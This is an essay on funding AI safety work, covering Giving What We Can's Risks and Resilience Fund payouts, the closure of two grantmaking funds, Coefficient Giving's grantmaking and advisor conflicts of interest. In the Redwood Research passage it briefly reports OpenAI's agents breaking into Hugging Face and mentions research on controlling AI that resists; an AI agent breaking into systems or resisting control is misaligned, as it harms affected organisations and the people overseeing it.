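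When Hoeijmakers, Townsend and colleagues (2023) announced the funds in *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds*, some readers asked why they were needed, since EA Funds already let people give to a whole cause and leave the choices to experts. Hoeijmakers replied that EA Funds mostly considered projects that applied to it and relied on a limited group of grantmakers. Giving What We Can wanted its own funds to eventually draw on nearly every impact-focused evaluator, including Founders Pledge. The Risks and Resilience Fund, which covered catastrophic risks, never did so. Until both of its recipients announced their closure, it did little except divide gifts between the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF).

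### Where the money went

The research team pools donations and pays them out quarterly. Giving What We Can's rules allow three kinds of grant:

- to a fund run by an evaluator that the team has reviewed;
- to a charity that such an evaluator recommends, for example METR on Longview's advice;
- to a project that the team itself believes in, which it expects to be rare.

Every payment it has listed so far was of the first kind. The researchers planned to give each fund half because they couldn't tell which would use the money better.

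Donations were slow to reach grantmakers. The second payment, of £66,882 and $100,789 for the two funds together, covered gifts from January to March 2024 but went out in June or July. A gift made in early January therefore took about six months to arrive, and the grantmaker still had to choose a grant.

The table shows the payments from July 2025 to June 2026. Amounts are rounded, but the totals were calculated from unrounded figures. The LTFF's last €8,481 arrived in July 2026.

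| Payment | ECF, $ | ECF, £ | ECF, € | LTFF, $ | LTFF, £ | LTFF, € |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 325,156 | 44,870 | – | – | – | – |
| October 2025 | 24,983 | 13,508 | 18,505 | – | – | – |
| December 2025 | 26,637 | 13,558 | – | 376,775 | 71,936 | 24,816 |
| March 2026 | 59,623 | 16,501 | 20,111 | 59,623 | 16,501 | 13,801 |
| June 2026 | 68,672 | 37,835 | 8,481 | 68,672 | 37,835 | 8,481 |
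| **Total** | **505,070** | **126,271** | **47,098** | **505,070** | **126,271** | **47,098** |

The totals match to the cent. The dollars alone would pay for about six ECF grants or 13 LTFF grants at the average sizes the two funds had reported earlier. Nearly two-thirds of each fund's dollars came from the July 2025 round, which was more than four times as large as March's. One or two big gifts could explain this, though Giving What We Can doesn't say whether they do.

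The LTFF got nothing in July or October 2025 and then a very large payment in December. Giving What We Can explains that the December dollars include money from earlier months, which it had held back because EA Funds was merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The figures support this explanation, since the LTFF's December payments in dollars and pounds equal the ECF's July, October and December payments combined. In euros, the LTFF got €6,311 more than the ECF had received over those months, and the March payments evened this out.

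$350,138 and £58,378 reached the LTFF between two and five months late. The delay may not have held up any grants, because the LTFF still had about $3.7 million when its managers announced the closure in August 2026. But as of November 2025, the list of payments showed the fund sending all its money to Longview for half a year, although it was supposed to split the money equally.

Since its first payment in early 2024, the Risks and Resilience Fund has sent each recipient about $725,000, £216,000 and €61,000. The 2023 reviews of the two funds took about 20 researcher-days, which is little time for directing this much money. It is less clear how much the reviews changed where people gave, since many of the fund's donors might have given to the LTFF or the ECF anyway. Other funds lost their recommendations in 2023 without a review. Giving What We Can had recommended Founders Pledge's Global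 Catastrophic Risks Fund because it trusted Founders Pledge, and dropped the fund when the researchers decided to recommend only evaluators they had investigated.

### Gifts made before October 2026

According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, donations that arrived before October 2026 still go to the ECF and the LTFF, each of which planned a last round of grants for late 2026. Giving What We Can believes both still have enough grantmaking capacity to use the money well.

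Suppose a donor gave $1,000 in September. Under the usual split, $500 goes to Longview's final round and $500 to the LTFF. If the LTFF's managers divide that $500 as *Closing the LTFF* describes for their remaining balance, they keep control of up to $375 and at least $125 goes to the Transformative AI Fund.

The September donor's $125 may not follow this route, because Giving What We Can says only that the LTFF's managers will allocate the final balance. But the LTFF probably hadn't spent all the money it received in June when it announced its closure two months later. So some people who gave to the Risks and Resilience Fund in the spring have probably helped start a fund that the researchers behind their fund hadn't reviewed.

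### One evaluator out of eight

Giving What We Can wanted to complete several reviews in 2026. It approached eight possible evaluators, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. Giving What We Can doesn't name the others or explain why each wasn't. The evaluator under review also has to do work, finding records and answering questions, and a fund that opened in August has few records to provide.

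Giving What We Can could have avoided some of this. It dropped its plan to review Founders Pledge's fund in 2024, and its 2025 round covered only global health. If Founders Pledge's fund had passed a review in either year, the Risks and Resilience Fund could have sent its money there when the other two funds closed.

The nuclear fund is an awkward replacement for them. It tries to discourage destabilizing weapons, slow the arms race and keep conventional wars from turning nuclear. AI is relevant to this work mainly because it could complicate a leader's decisions in a crisis. Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* quotes Longview's estimate that only about 0.005% of philanthropy goes to nuclear risk. The field's largest funder decided in 2020 to wind down its work, which halved the available money. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the Consortium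 to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which funds similar work, received nearly 500 applications in its first round and could fund only $5.4 million of more than $68 million in promising proposals.

The nuclear fund also faces an easier test than a new fund would have faced a year ago. Giving What We Can no longer relies on any continuing fund in this area, so its rules only require the nuclear fund to be plausibly among the best options easily available to donors. The researchers aimed to have their result ready by December 2026 but hadn't published one by the end of the first week of that month.

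If the nuclear fund passes its review, Giving What We Can will recommend it and probably give it a share of the donations that arrived from October to December. Giving What We Can doesn't expect to give the fund all of that money, because its donors hold a range of views about which risks matter most. It will hold the rest, or the whole amount if the nuclear fund fails, until it finishes a larger set of reviews in early 2027. EA Funds has agreed to a review of the Transformative AI Fund, but other candidates haven't confirmed. Giving What We Can expects to return to quarterly payments from the second quarter of 2027.

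The two funds together received $119,246, £33,002 and €33,912 in the March 2026 payments. If another quarter were similar, Giving What We Can could be holding an amount in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Is it right to wait?

Giving What We Can is waiting because donors chose this fund to be confident in where their money goes, and a decision made sooner would be less informed. If the reviews finish on time, the wait will delay a gift made in October 2026 by perhaps only three months, since under the normal schedule it would probably have left the fund early in 2027.

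Whether a donor should wait for reviews depends on how much they improve the choice and how fast the money loses value. For example, if one unreviewed fund does 8 points of good per $100,000 and another does 4, picking one blindly does 6 in expectation. If a review always identifies the better fund, waiting is better as long as the money loses less than a quarter of its value in the meantime, because three-quarters of 8 is 6. If the review identifies the better fund only half the time and the donor otherwise splits the money equally, waiting does 7 points of good in expectation before any loss of value, and a loss of about 14% cancels the gain.

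The second assumption is closer to what happened in 2023, when the researchers studied two funds and couldn't say which was better. They may not learn much more this time. In early 2027 the Transformative AI Fund will have been open for about six months, which is long enough to see how it chooses grants and how quickly it answers applicants, but not what most of the grants achieve. A review can still be very useful if the researchers find a bad fund, because that matters more than ranking two good ones.

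The argument against waiting to donate rests on the money that employees of AI companies may soon give away. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, asked in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) whether to draw on savings to donate more right away. Many Anthropic employees care about effective giving, and Kaufman expected that after the company's stock market listing, the projects worth supporting might be short of capacity rather than money. Because organizations take time to grow, a donation that helps one prepare could do more good than the same donation a year or two later.

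Events have strengthened this argument. Kaufman was working from a possible valuation of $300 billion and a prediction market forecast that Anthropic would list around June 2027. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company listed in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, about when Giving What We Can expects to release the money it is holding. A few hundred thousand dollars would matter more before then than after, although nobody knows how much of the new money will go to AI safety, since global health and animal welfare charities are hoping for it too.

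Large funders are already acting on similar reasoning. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) explains that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are spending faster because they expect much more philanthropic money in the coming years. They want to fund good programs now and create programs that later donors can expand. That commitment is for global health, but the second reason applies at least as well to AI safety, where fewer organizations are ready to grow. EA Funds created the Transformative AI Fund based on the same reasoning.

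*Contra MacAskill on saving money* argues against investing now to give during a later period of very rapid AI progress, because by then the important decisions will have been made or money will be abundant. Even a donor who accepts this argument has little reason to worry about a three-month delay, since the dispute is about saving for years.

The windfall may also shrink or never arrive. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft thought the chance was above the 10% Claude had suggested. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could hit several of the field's main funders at once. Cash held in reserve would then be scarce and useful. Another commenter pointed out that funding might be worth much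 less after such a crash, presumably because slower progress would make the danger less urgent.

A shortage of trusted judgment could be a better reason to wait. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* thinks a lack of vetting and clear public reasoning holds the field back, and still will in a couple of years. If new donors arrive in spring 2027 and find recent reviews of several AI funds, the reviews could influence far more money than the Risks and Resilience Fund holds. But Giving What We Can could produce those reviews without holding anyone's donations. The same commenter advised giving substantially to something you think is good and publishing your reasons.

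A delay of one quarter seems defensible for a fund that exists to follow its researchers' conclusions. A longer delay would be hard to justify, and there is some risk of one because seven of eight evaluators weren't ready in 2026. If no evaluator passes, Giving What We Can plans to have its researchers consult experts and choose grants themselves until they find an evaluator they can rely on. It hasn't said what it will do if the reviews are late. Setting a date to start using the same fallback would protect donors from waiting into 2028.

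### "Recommended" and "supported"

Giving What We Can suggests three other funds to people who want their money distributed sooner or who have a particular view of the risks: Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, the Transformative AI Fund and the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. It accepts donations for all three but recommends none of them.

A *recommended* program is backed by an evaluator that the research team has investigated and decided to rely on. A *supported* program meets a much lower standard, which is that it works on an important problem and takes what Giving What We Can calls a "reasonably promising approach". The researchers judge this from public information alone, without reading the program's grant files or questioning its managers. The supported label isn't a criticism. The Transformative AI Fund, for example, has it because the fund is new, and the nuclear fund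 would have qualified for a recommendation under the rules that applied before 2023.

The Transformative AI Fund is the closest match for a donor who accepts the argument for giving early, because it aims to make grants quickly and started with less than $1 million. Founders Pledge's fund suits such a donor less well. It began 2026 with a large unspent balance, so a gift there could easily wait longer than one to the Risks and Resilience Fund. A gift to the nuclear fund would avoid the wait but pay for very little work on AI.

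People with a recurring donation to the Risks and Resilience Fund have the most reason to check what it is doing. In September 2026, a Giving What We Can page promoting the fund still said that its researchers had vetted the best options in this area and paid out every quarter, so donors never had to track the field themselves. That was fair for a single gift made that month, but a monthly donation set up the same day would have come under the new rules from October.

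## Coefficient Giving, national giving organizations and general charity raters

Donors who don't want to wait for Giving What We Can's next reviews can get advice elsewhere. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, now advises other donors too. National giving organizations pass on evaluators' recommendations. Charity Navigator rates American charities of every kind, mostly on their finances and governance.

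### What Coefficient Giving offers other donors

Most of the money Coefficient directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. When Coefficient dropped the name Open Philanthropy in November 2025, it also began offering free advice to anyone with a significant amount to give. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reports that there is no firm minimum. But for AI, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) invites donors to get in touch if they give at least $250,000 a year.

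Staff put together a set of suggested grants for each donor every quarter or year. They also help assess projects that donors have found, or point donors to pooled funds run by others. In October 2025 they were advising more than 20 people who gave substantial sums to AI safety. Across all causes, Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

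Coefficient tells AI donors that its recommendations to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant Good Ventures would make. It says these opportunities remain because Good Ventures declines some strong projects and others need a different kind of backer. A conservative policy group is more persuasive if it has conservative donors, and a group working on European policy if it has European ones. A factor of two is easy to believe for a project that the largest funder won't support, but five is a much bigger claim, and Coefficient doesn't show a calculation for either figure.

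Many grantees also want Good Ventures to provide less than half of their budget, so $1 from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to add about $1. In this case the foundation gives more when somebody else gives, whereas it withdrew in the earlier example of the $100,000 gift. As with the match for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the extra money comes out of its other grants.

Each December, Coefficient's staff suggest a short list of organizations to people with less to give. METR was the only AI safety organization on the list that Coefficient Giving (2025) published. The technical AI safety team praised METR's research and its role in persuading AI companies to adopt safety policies. Nine major companies had such policies by then, and five had publicly credited METR with helping. The team thought more money would help METR hire people who could otherwise work for those companies.

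METR was not a Coefficient grantee, so a gift to it was unlikely to free Coefficient's money for something else. The list doesn't explain why Coefficient didn't fund an organization it admired so much. Staff warned that a suggestion isn't necessarily the best option in its area, and that they didn't expect the brief write-ups to persuade anyone who didn't already trust the person making the suggestion. On the same list, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, recommended GiveWell partly because its exhaustive public write-ups give donors confidence.

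### How its staff choose grants

Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees itself, though it sometimes invites applications. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. An investigator talks to a promising organization and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree the idea is worth pursuing, the investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the organization's time. The investigator then writes up the full case, and managers decide within a week or two. A legally separate funding partner checks the grant and pays it. More than 99.5% of grants that reach this last step go through, so the decision is effectively made earlier.

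In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its grantmaking much faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Twelve days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who wants to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, staff approved $10 million for him. The Long-Term Future Fund had typically taken 29 days to decide on far smaller grants.

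Coefficient moves quickly because it thinks AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years, and because organizations need time to grow. If it is right about the timing, a few extra bad grants are acceptable. But fewer people now have to agree before a bad grant is made, and the grants are larger. In 2026 Coefficient approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

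Staff can also miss work they don't know about. In a call for research proposals, Coefficient Giving said its list of topics was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with." Berger has admitted that Coefficient was late to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a much smaller pooled fund, was already making grants in this area before Coefficient raised its own spending on it from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A small advisor can therefore still be useful by noticing something before Coefficient does.

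### Why every smaller advisor has to ask what Coefficient will fund

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025 probably includes some other grants.) In September 2026, Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion by the end of the year. The estimates Manifund has collected for the main AI safety funders in 2026 total about $1.8 billion, though some money is counted twice. Coefficient accounts for more than half of that total.

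Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, or about $11 million a day. Longview's Frontier AI Fund paid out roughly that daily amount in its first nine months. When one funder is this much bigger than the rest, its plans can affect what a donation achieves more than anything about the organization receiving it.

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they resist, is one example. It was one of two groups that OpenAI called in after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood got $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for the next two years. A donor who gave Redwood $100,000 in October 2025, thinking it was short of money, would have given less than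 0.3% of what Coefficient gave a month later.

Predicting these grants is hard even with inside information. In a March 2026 letter, Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not grow dramatically that year because staff might spend their time starting new organizations. Six months later, that giving was on course to almost triple. An advisor who relied on the letter would have expected far larger funding gaps than there were.

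Some good organizations are still short of money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 appeal for job applicants, a Coefficient grantmaker argues that the shortage is of staff to investigate grants. One reader was puzzled and named five groups, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient likes might still have a gap. They have different implications for a donor:

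| Why the gap remains | What an outside gift probably does |
|---|---|
| The group wants a wider range of funders | Adds to its budget, and may unlock more from Coefficient |
| The next project is useful but below Coefficient's funding bar | Pays for work that Coefficient considers worse than its other options |
| The group has only recently become able to use more | Gets the work started sooner, but may replace a later grant |
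| The group is waiting for Coefficient to investigate it | The same |

A group with a gap of the first kind could be an excellent choice, while one with a gap of the second kind suits only a donor who disagrees with Coefficient's judgment. The two kinds of gap look the same from outside. The research group Forethought tries to address this in its appeal. *Forethought has room for more funding* says that both Coefficient and Longview have endorsed the group and are pitching it to other donors, which sounds more like the first kind.

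The reader also compared Coefficient with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends Jaan Tallinn's money and hires people for a month or two to pick promising groups that seem short of funds. The reader argued that if this approach works, Coefficient could ease its staff shortage by copying it, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop using it. The grantmaker replied that Coefficient's new staff would mostly work out what the field lacks and recruit founders to supply it, which takes far longer than answering applications. The grantmaker also knew unfavorable things about a few of the fund's grantees and wondered whether people with more time would have chosen them.

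This explains why Coefficient is short of staff, but not why a group it already likes should wait in a queue. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell the other fund which reason applied to each applicant. Small advisors would benefit from the same information, and Nottingham had asked for something similar.

Coefficient publishes less than that. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds has a public database that lists the vast majority of its grants, leaving out a few to protect grantees. Until mid-2025, most grants also had a page with a short summary. New grants usually appear in the database within a few months. At $1 billion a year, a database that is three months behind is missing about $250 million of grants, some of which will have filled the funding gaps a donor is considering.

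### A German platform that lists Founders Pledge's fund

National giving organizations mostly leave the choice of charities to outside evaluators. Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform founded in 2019, attracted donors by offering charities that others had evaluated in popular causes such as global health, climate change and animal welfare. AI safety is harder for a national organization to handle because there is no equivalent of GiveWell whose recommendations it can adopt.

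Another German platform, bcause, has listed Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Its page for the fund, bcause's *Founders Pledge*, lists five dangers: advanced AI, war between great powers, pandemics, nuclear war and new military technology. The page also has a heading for bcause's own quality criteria. But Founders Pledge chooses the grants, so the donor relies on managers outside bcause.

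Such a platform can help donors mainly in practical ways. Forethought, for example, offers tax-deductible giving in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, but not in Germany. For a German donor with a marginal tax rate of 42%, a deductible gift of €1,000 has a net cost of €580. Without the deduction, the donor could give only €580 for the same net cost. The deduction therefore makes the gift 72% larger, a bigger difference than Giving What We Can could establish between the two funds it reviewed.

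Donors can easily mistake a local list for a second opinion. If organizations in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland all list a fund because they trust Founders Pledge, a donor who checks all three lists gets only Founders Pledge's view. Giving What We Can hopes its reviews will help other giving organizations decide which evaluators to trust, but it has never reviewed this fund.

The closures of 2026 made this kind of borrowing riskier. The LTFF's old page, EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, directs visitors to the Transformative AI Fund. A national organization that had listed the LTFF could swap the names and links, but its donors would be relying on a review of a different team. Organizations that listed Founders Pledge's fund avoided this problem because that fund stayed open.

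### FAR.AI on Charity Navigator

Charity Navigator looks at charities directly but hardly considers the questions that AI safety evaluators spend their time on. American charities file a yearly tax form with details of their income, spending and governance, and Charity Navigator turns many of these details into scores. Its measures include the share of spending that goes to programs, the ratio of debts to assets, whether most of the board is independent, and whether the charity has an outside audit and a conflict-of-interest policy.

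Some of the measures are very easy to pass. On Charity Navigator, the MIND Research Institute, a mathematics education charity, scored 100% on one item for giving its website address on its tax form.

FAR.AI, which Founders Pledge recommends for technical research, has no star rating because Charity Navigator hasn't received the public data it needs to produce one, according to its page *FAR AI, Inc*. FAR.AI manages its own profile on the site, so it isn't hiding from donors, and the funders behind its $30 million had far more information than Charity Navigator uses. The missing rating is therefore no reason to avoid FAR.AI.

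A perfect rating wouldn't have been much of a reason to choose FAR.AI either. The best evidence for the organization is that its research led Google to change Gemini, and the finance and governance measures would be the same if Google had ignored that research.

Giving What We Can advises against using Charity Navigator to find the charities with the most impact, because comparing impact isn't the site's main purpose. It also objects to the "overhead myth," the idea that a charity with low administrative costs must be a good one, and prefers to look at whether a charity's programs make a difference. Suppose two research groups each spend $1 million. The first puts $900,000 into research that does 2 points of good per $100,000, and the second puts $700,000 into research that does 6 points per $100,000. The second group does more good, 42 points compared with 18, despite its higher overhead.

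The share spent on programs is also a poor test of waste. Researchers' salaries count as program spending, so an AI safety group that overpaid its researchers would look more efficient. Hiring a good accountant, or someone to protect dangerous test results from theft, could make a group look less efficient.

The best argument for these ratings is that they can catch dishonesty and insolvency, which do happen in this field. The tax form that larger American charities file now includes a question about losses like the 2009 theft from the Singularity Institute. MIRI, the institute's successor, lists a whistleblower policy, a conflict of interest policy and a document retention policy in *Transparency and Financials*. These policies make it harder for one person to take money unnoticed, but they wouldn't have made the institute's theory of Friendly AI more likely to be right.

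Suppose 2% of charities have a problem serious enough to waste a donor's whole gift, and ratings reveal half of those problems. Checking a charity's rating before giving $1,000 then saves $10 on average. That is worth five minutes, but it is tiny compared with the difference between funding a good research group and a mediocre one. The check saves less if an advisor such as Longview has already checked the charity's governance.

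The check is most useful to people who have found a small group by themselves. It relies on forms that describe a past year, which can be badly out of date for a nonprofit that has just doubled its staff. If a charity has no rating, as with FAR.AI, a donor can ask for its latest tax form, which American charities generally have to show to anyone who asks.

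## The advisors compared: independence, conflicts of interest and disclosure

Founders Pledge, Longview, Giving What We Can, EA Funds and Coefficient Giving serve different donors and publish different amounts of their reasoning.

| Advisor | Serves | Recommends | Use of numbers for AI safety | Publishes | Who pays for the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge | Entrepreneurs; its fund is open to anyone | Charities and its own fund | Internal forecasts, no cost-effectiveness estimates | Reports on charities and grants, with few objections | Donors, including Open Philanthropy from 2016 |
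| Longview | Donors giving $100,000 or more | Individual grants and its private funds | Forecasts for each grant | Little; full reports go to donors | Open Philanthropy and other donors |
| Giving What We Can | The general public | Evaluators and funds | No standard score | Its reviews of evaluators | Open Philanthropy (about half in early 2025) and individuals |
| EA Funds | Donors of any size | Its own funds | The LTFF scored applications from -5 to +5 | Quarterly reports promised for the new fund | Part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity |
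| Coefficient Giving | Good Ventures and other large donors | Individual grants and other people's funds | Says its suggestions are two to five times as good as its own next grant | A database of most grants | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |

Longview, Giving What We Can and Coefficient don't charge donors for advice. Longview and Giving What We Can have covered much of the cost with money from Coefficient.

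### Who pays the advisors

Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, first supported Founders Pledge in 2016, with $1,032,947 over two years. *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* describes a $5,222,653 renewal meant to let Founders Pledge's staff spend less time raising money for their own organization and more time recruiting entrepreneurs. *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)* records another $1,500,000. The three grants total about $7.8 million, but the last came more than three years before Founders Pledge's guide to advanced AI, so they are weak evidence that Coefficient influenced it.

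Longview has received more, and more recently. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* covers four grants totaling about $4 million, *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (2023)* records another $1.1 million, and *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* records the largest grant, $15.2 million. All of this money, about $20 million, was for operating costs.

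As of early 2025, Giving What We Can got about half its funding from Open Philanthropy and none from any other foundation. Giving What We Can's *Transparency* lists this as a potential conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy also funds many of the evaluators that Giving What We Can relies on. Giving What We Can doesn't charge donors or the organizations it recommends, so fees give it no reason to favor any of them.

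GiveWell has a stricter safeguard, which caps Coefficient's support at 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). If Coefficient withdrew, GiveWell would have to replace at most a fifth of its operating budget, while Giving What We Can would have to replace half, based on the 2025 figure.

Coefficient wants other donors to fill gaps that it can't or won't fill, so it has little to gain from an advisor who wastes their money. Nothing in the grant records suggests that it asked for particular recommendations. Its funding is more likely to affect which advisors exist. A funder naturally pays the running costs of people whose judgment it respects, so the advisors that grow tend to think as it does. An advisor that considered Coefficient's AI grants harmful would have to find funding elsewhere.

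The dependence also makes it awkward for Giving What We Can to criticize Coefficient, which provides half its budget. Giving What We Can has never reviewed Coefficient, even though Coefficient could end up deciding where part of a gift to the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) went.

### Who works with whom

Sjir Hoeijmakers, who led research at Giving What We Can during the 2023 reviews and later became its interim chief executive, used to work at Founders Pledge. Giving What We Can also discloses that he sits on the committee managing Founders Pledge's fund for the distant future. These ties don't seem to have protected Founders Pledge, whose health fund failed its review in 2024.

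The conflict of interest over the ECF was more serious. Giving What We Can had started the fund, chosen Longview to run it and written its public reports. The two organizations were also projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Townsend discloses all this prominently in the review. Giving What We Can reduced the conflict by giving Longview full ownership of the fund and no longer writing for it, but it decided this only partway through the review. When the review began, it was still considering several options for the fund's future.

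Longview Philanthropy says the ECF's grants had "input from the Giving What We Can research team," a tie that gets less attention. If the researchers gave this input before the review, they were partly assessing their own advice.

Three of the four evaluators that passed in 2023 shared a legal parent, Effective Ventures, with Giving What We Can. They were the ECF and two funds run by EA Funds, the Animal Welfare Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). This sample is too small to show bias, and the researchers may have been right about all three. But both of the funds they compared on catastrophic risks had the same conflict of interest, which gave them no reason to prefer one fund to the other but could have made them more willing to pass both. The researchers asked outside reviewers to comment, but it would have been a better safeguard to have someone outside Effective Ventures make the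 final decision.

The LTFF's managers often funded people they knew. *Request for Feedback*, a draft of the fund's conflict-of-interest policy, expected a significant fraction of grants to go to people or groups with whom the managers had a past relationship, so it let most such grants go ahead and asked managers to disclose the relationship when recommending one. The fund's rules barred managers from proposing or approving grants to their own organizations, which mattered because most of them had other jobs in the field. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023), for example, introduces one manager as a researcher at Rethink Priorities and another as the head of Lightcone Infrastructure.

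Disclosure was supposed to make up for the lenient rules, but by 2023 the fund was publishing its reasons for only a small minority of grants. Most donors therefore had little chance to see any disclosures, even if the managers were making them conscientiously.

Coefficient Giving handles conflicts of interest internally. Its grant investigators update a list of their relationships at least once a year, and its legal team then recommends what to do. The options range from telling the people who approve the grant about the conflict to bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. These rules are sensible, but outsiders can't tell how often Coefficient uses each option.

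### Four backers of one organization

Four funders have supported the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which advises the British government on extreme risks. Founders Pledge recommended it in 2023 and gave it $100,000 in 2026. The ECF gave it $150,000 in 2024. Open Philanthropy committed £4 million over three years, and Jaan Tallinn gave $1,083,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A donor could easily conclude that four separate teams had investigated CLTR and approved of it.

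The teams have some ties to one another. Open Philanthropy has paid part of the running costs of both Longview and Founders Pledge. Tallinn's gift to CLTR passed through Founders Pledge, though probably for administrative reasons, and the same round of grants included $522,000 for Longview. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. They are likely to ask the same experts for references, and Longview has shared internal reasoning with at least one other funder. Giving What We Can rightly counted this as good coordination, but it also makes the funders' conclusions less independent.

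None of this shows that the backers copied each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary recommenders, who may see things differently from full-time grantmakers. The backers also paid for different things. The ECF's grant was partly meant to show that CLTR had a range of donors, and Founders Pledge's 2026 grant paid for polls and press work. Both grants are weaker endorsements of CLTR as a whole than the 2023 recommendation was.

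An example shows how much independence matters. Suppose half of the policy groups seeking money are worth funding, and an advisor who investigates a group endorses it 80% of the time if it is worth funding and 40% of the time if it isn't. One endorsement raises the chance that the group is worth funding from 50% to 67%, because good groups get endorsements twice as often as the others.

Suppose half of all groups are good, and each advisor endorses 80% of the good groups and 40% of the others. If three advisors investigate separately, all three will endorse a good group 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and one of the others 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). A group with three endorsements is then eight times as likely to be good as not. But if two of the advisors just repeat the first one's conclusion, their endorsements add no evidence.

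| What the donor knows | Chance that the group is worth funding |
|---|---|
| One advisor endorses it | 67% |
| Three endorse it after separate investigations | 89% |
| Three endorse it, with an even chance that all are repeating one judgment | 74% |
| Three endorse it, all repeating one judgment | 67% |

Even a 50% chance that the advisors are repeating one judgment removes most of the value of the extra endorsements. Advisors who repeat one another always agree, while those who investigate separately often don't, so unanimous approval makes repetition more likely. In the example, it raises the probability of repetition from 50% to 68%.

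A fourth endorsement from someone who had definitely worked independently would raise the 74% to 85%, so one outside opinion adds more here than the second and third endorsements combined. Officials who used a policy group's advice, and can say what they would have done without it, might be the best source of outside opinion on a group like CLTR. Donors would probably learn more by asking an advisor what it found out that the others didn't already know than by counting endorsements.

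### Money from AI companies

So far the shared funder has mostly been Coefficient, whose money comes largely from Facebook shares. Employees of AI companies may soon become just as important. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program, in which the company matches pledged shares one for one, or three for one for longer-serving employees. One estimate, at $95 a share, puts the pledged shares at about $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion. If 1% of that total went to AI safety, it would be $760 million, or about two-fifths of Manifund's combined estimate for the main funders in 2026.

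The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is less certain. Canelakes notes that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided who will get the money or when. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns outright.

Critics worry about AI companies' staff funding the organizations that are supposed to scrutinize those companies. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, makes the argument most fully. Effective altruism, the movement behind much of this giving, encouraged people to work on AI safety. Some joined Anthropic and became rich, and the post argues that their donations will go through advisors the movement created. Even without anyone ordering it, the money will tend to go to groups whose research suits Anthropic rather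 than groups that want it to slow down or stop. The post compares this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. The researchers may be honest and the drugs may work, but the institute gradually becomes less able to say when a drug doesn't.

A reader added that the filtering begins earlier, when people decide whether to work at Anthropic. This seems right, and it means an unbiased advisor could still pass on the bias. In the earlier example of a pause campaign and a research group, the campaign was the better choice for donors who see more than about a 42% chance that safety is extremely hard. People who see the odds that way are less likely to take a job building AI. An advisor who faithfully applies each donor's worldview would therefore send most of Anthropic employees' money to research.

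The post deals fairly with several objections. Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, and some may fund its critics, as employees of drug companies sometimes do. Governments and older foundations, including Hewlett and MacArthur, are also spending more on AI safety. The post then offers predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits.
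- Groups that have called for binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field.
- METR will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds large amounts of government or other non-industry money.

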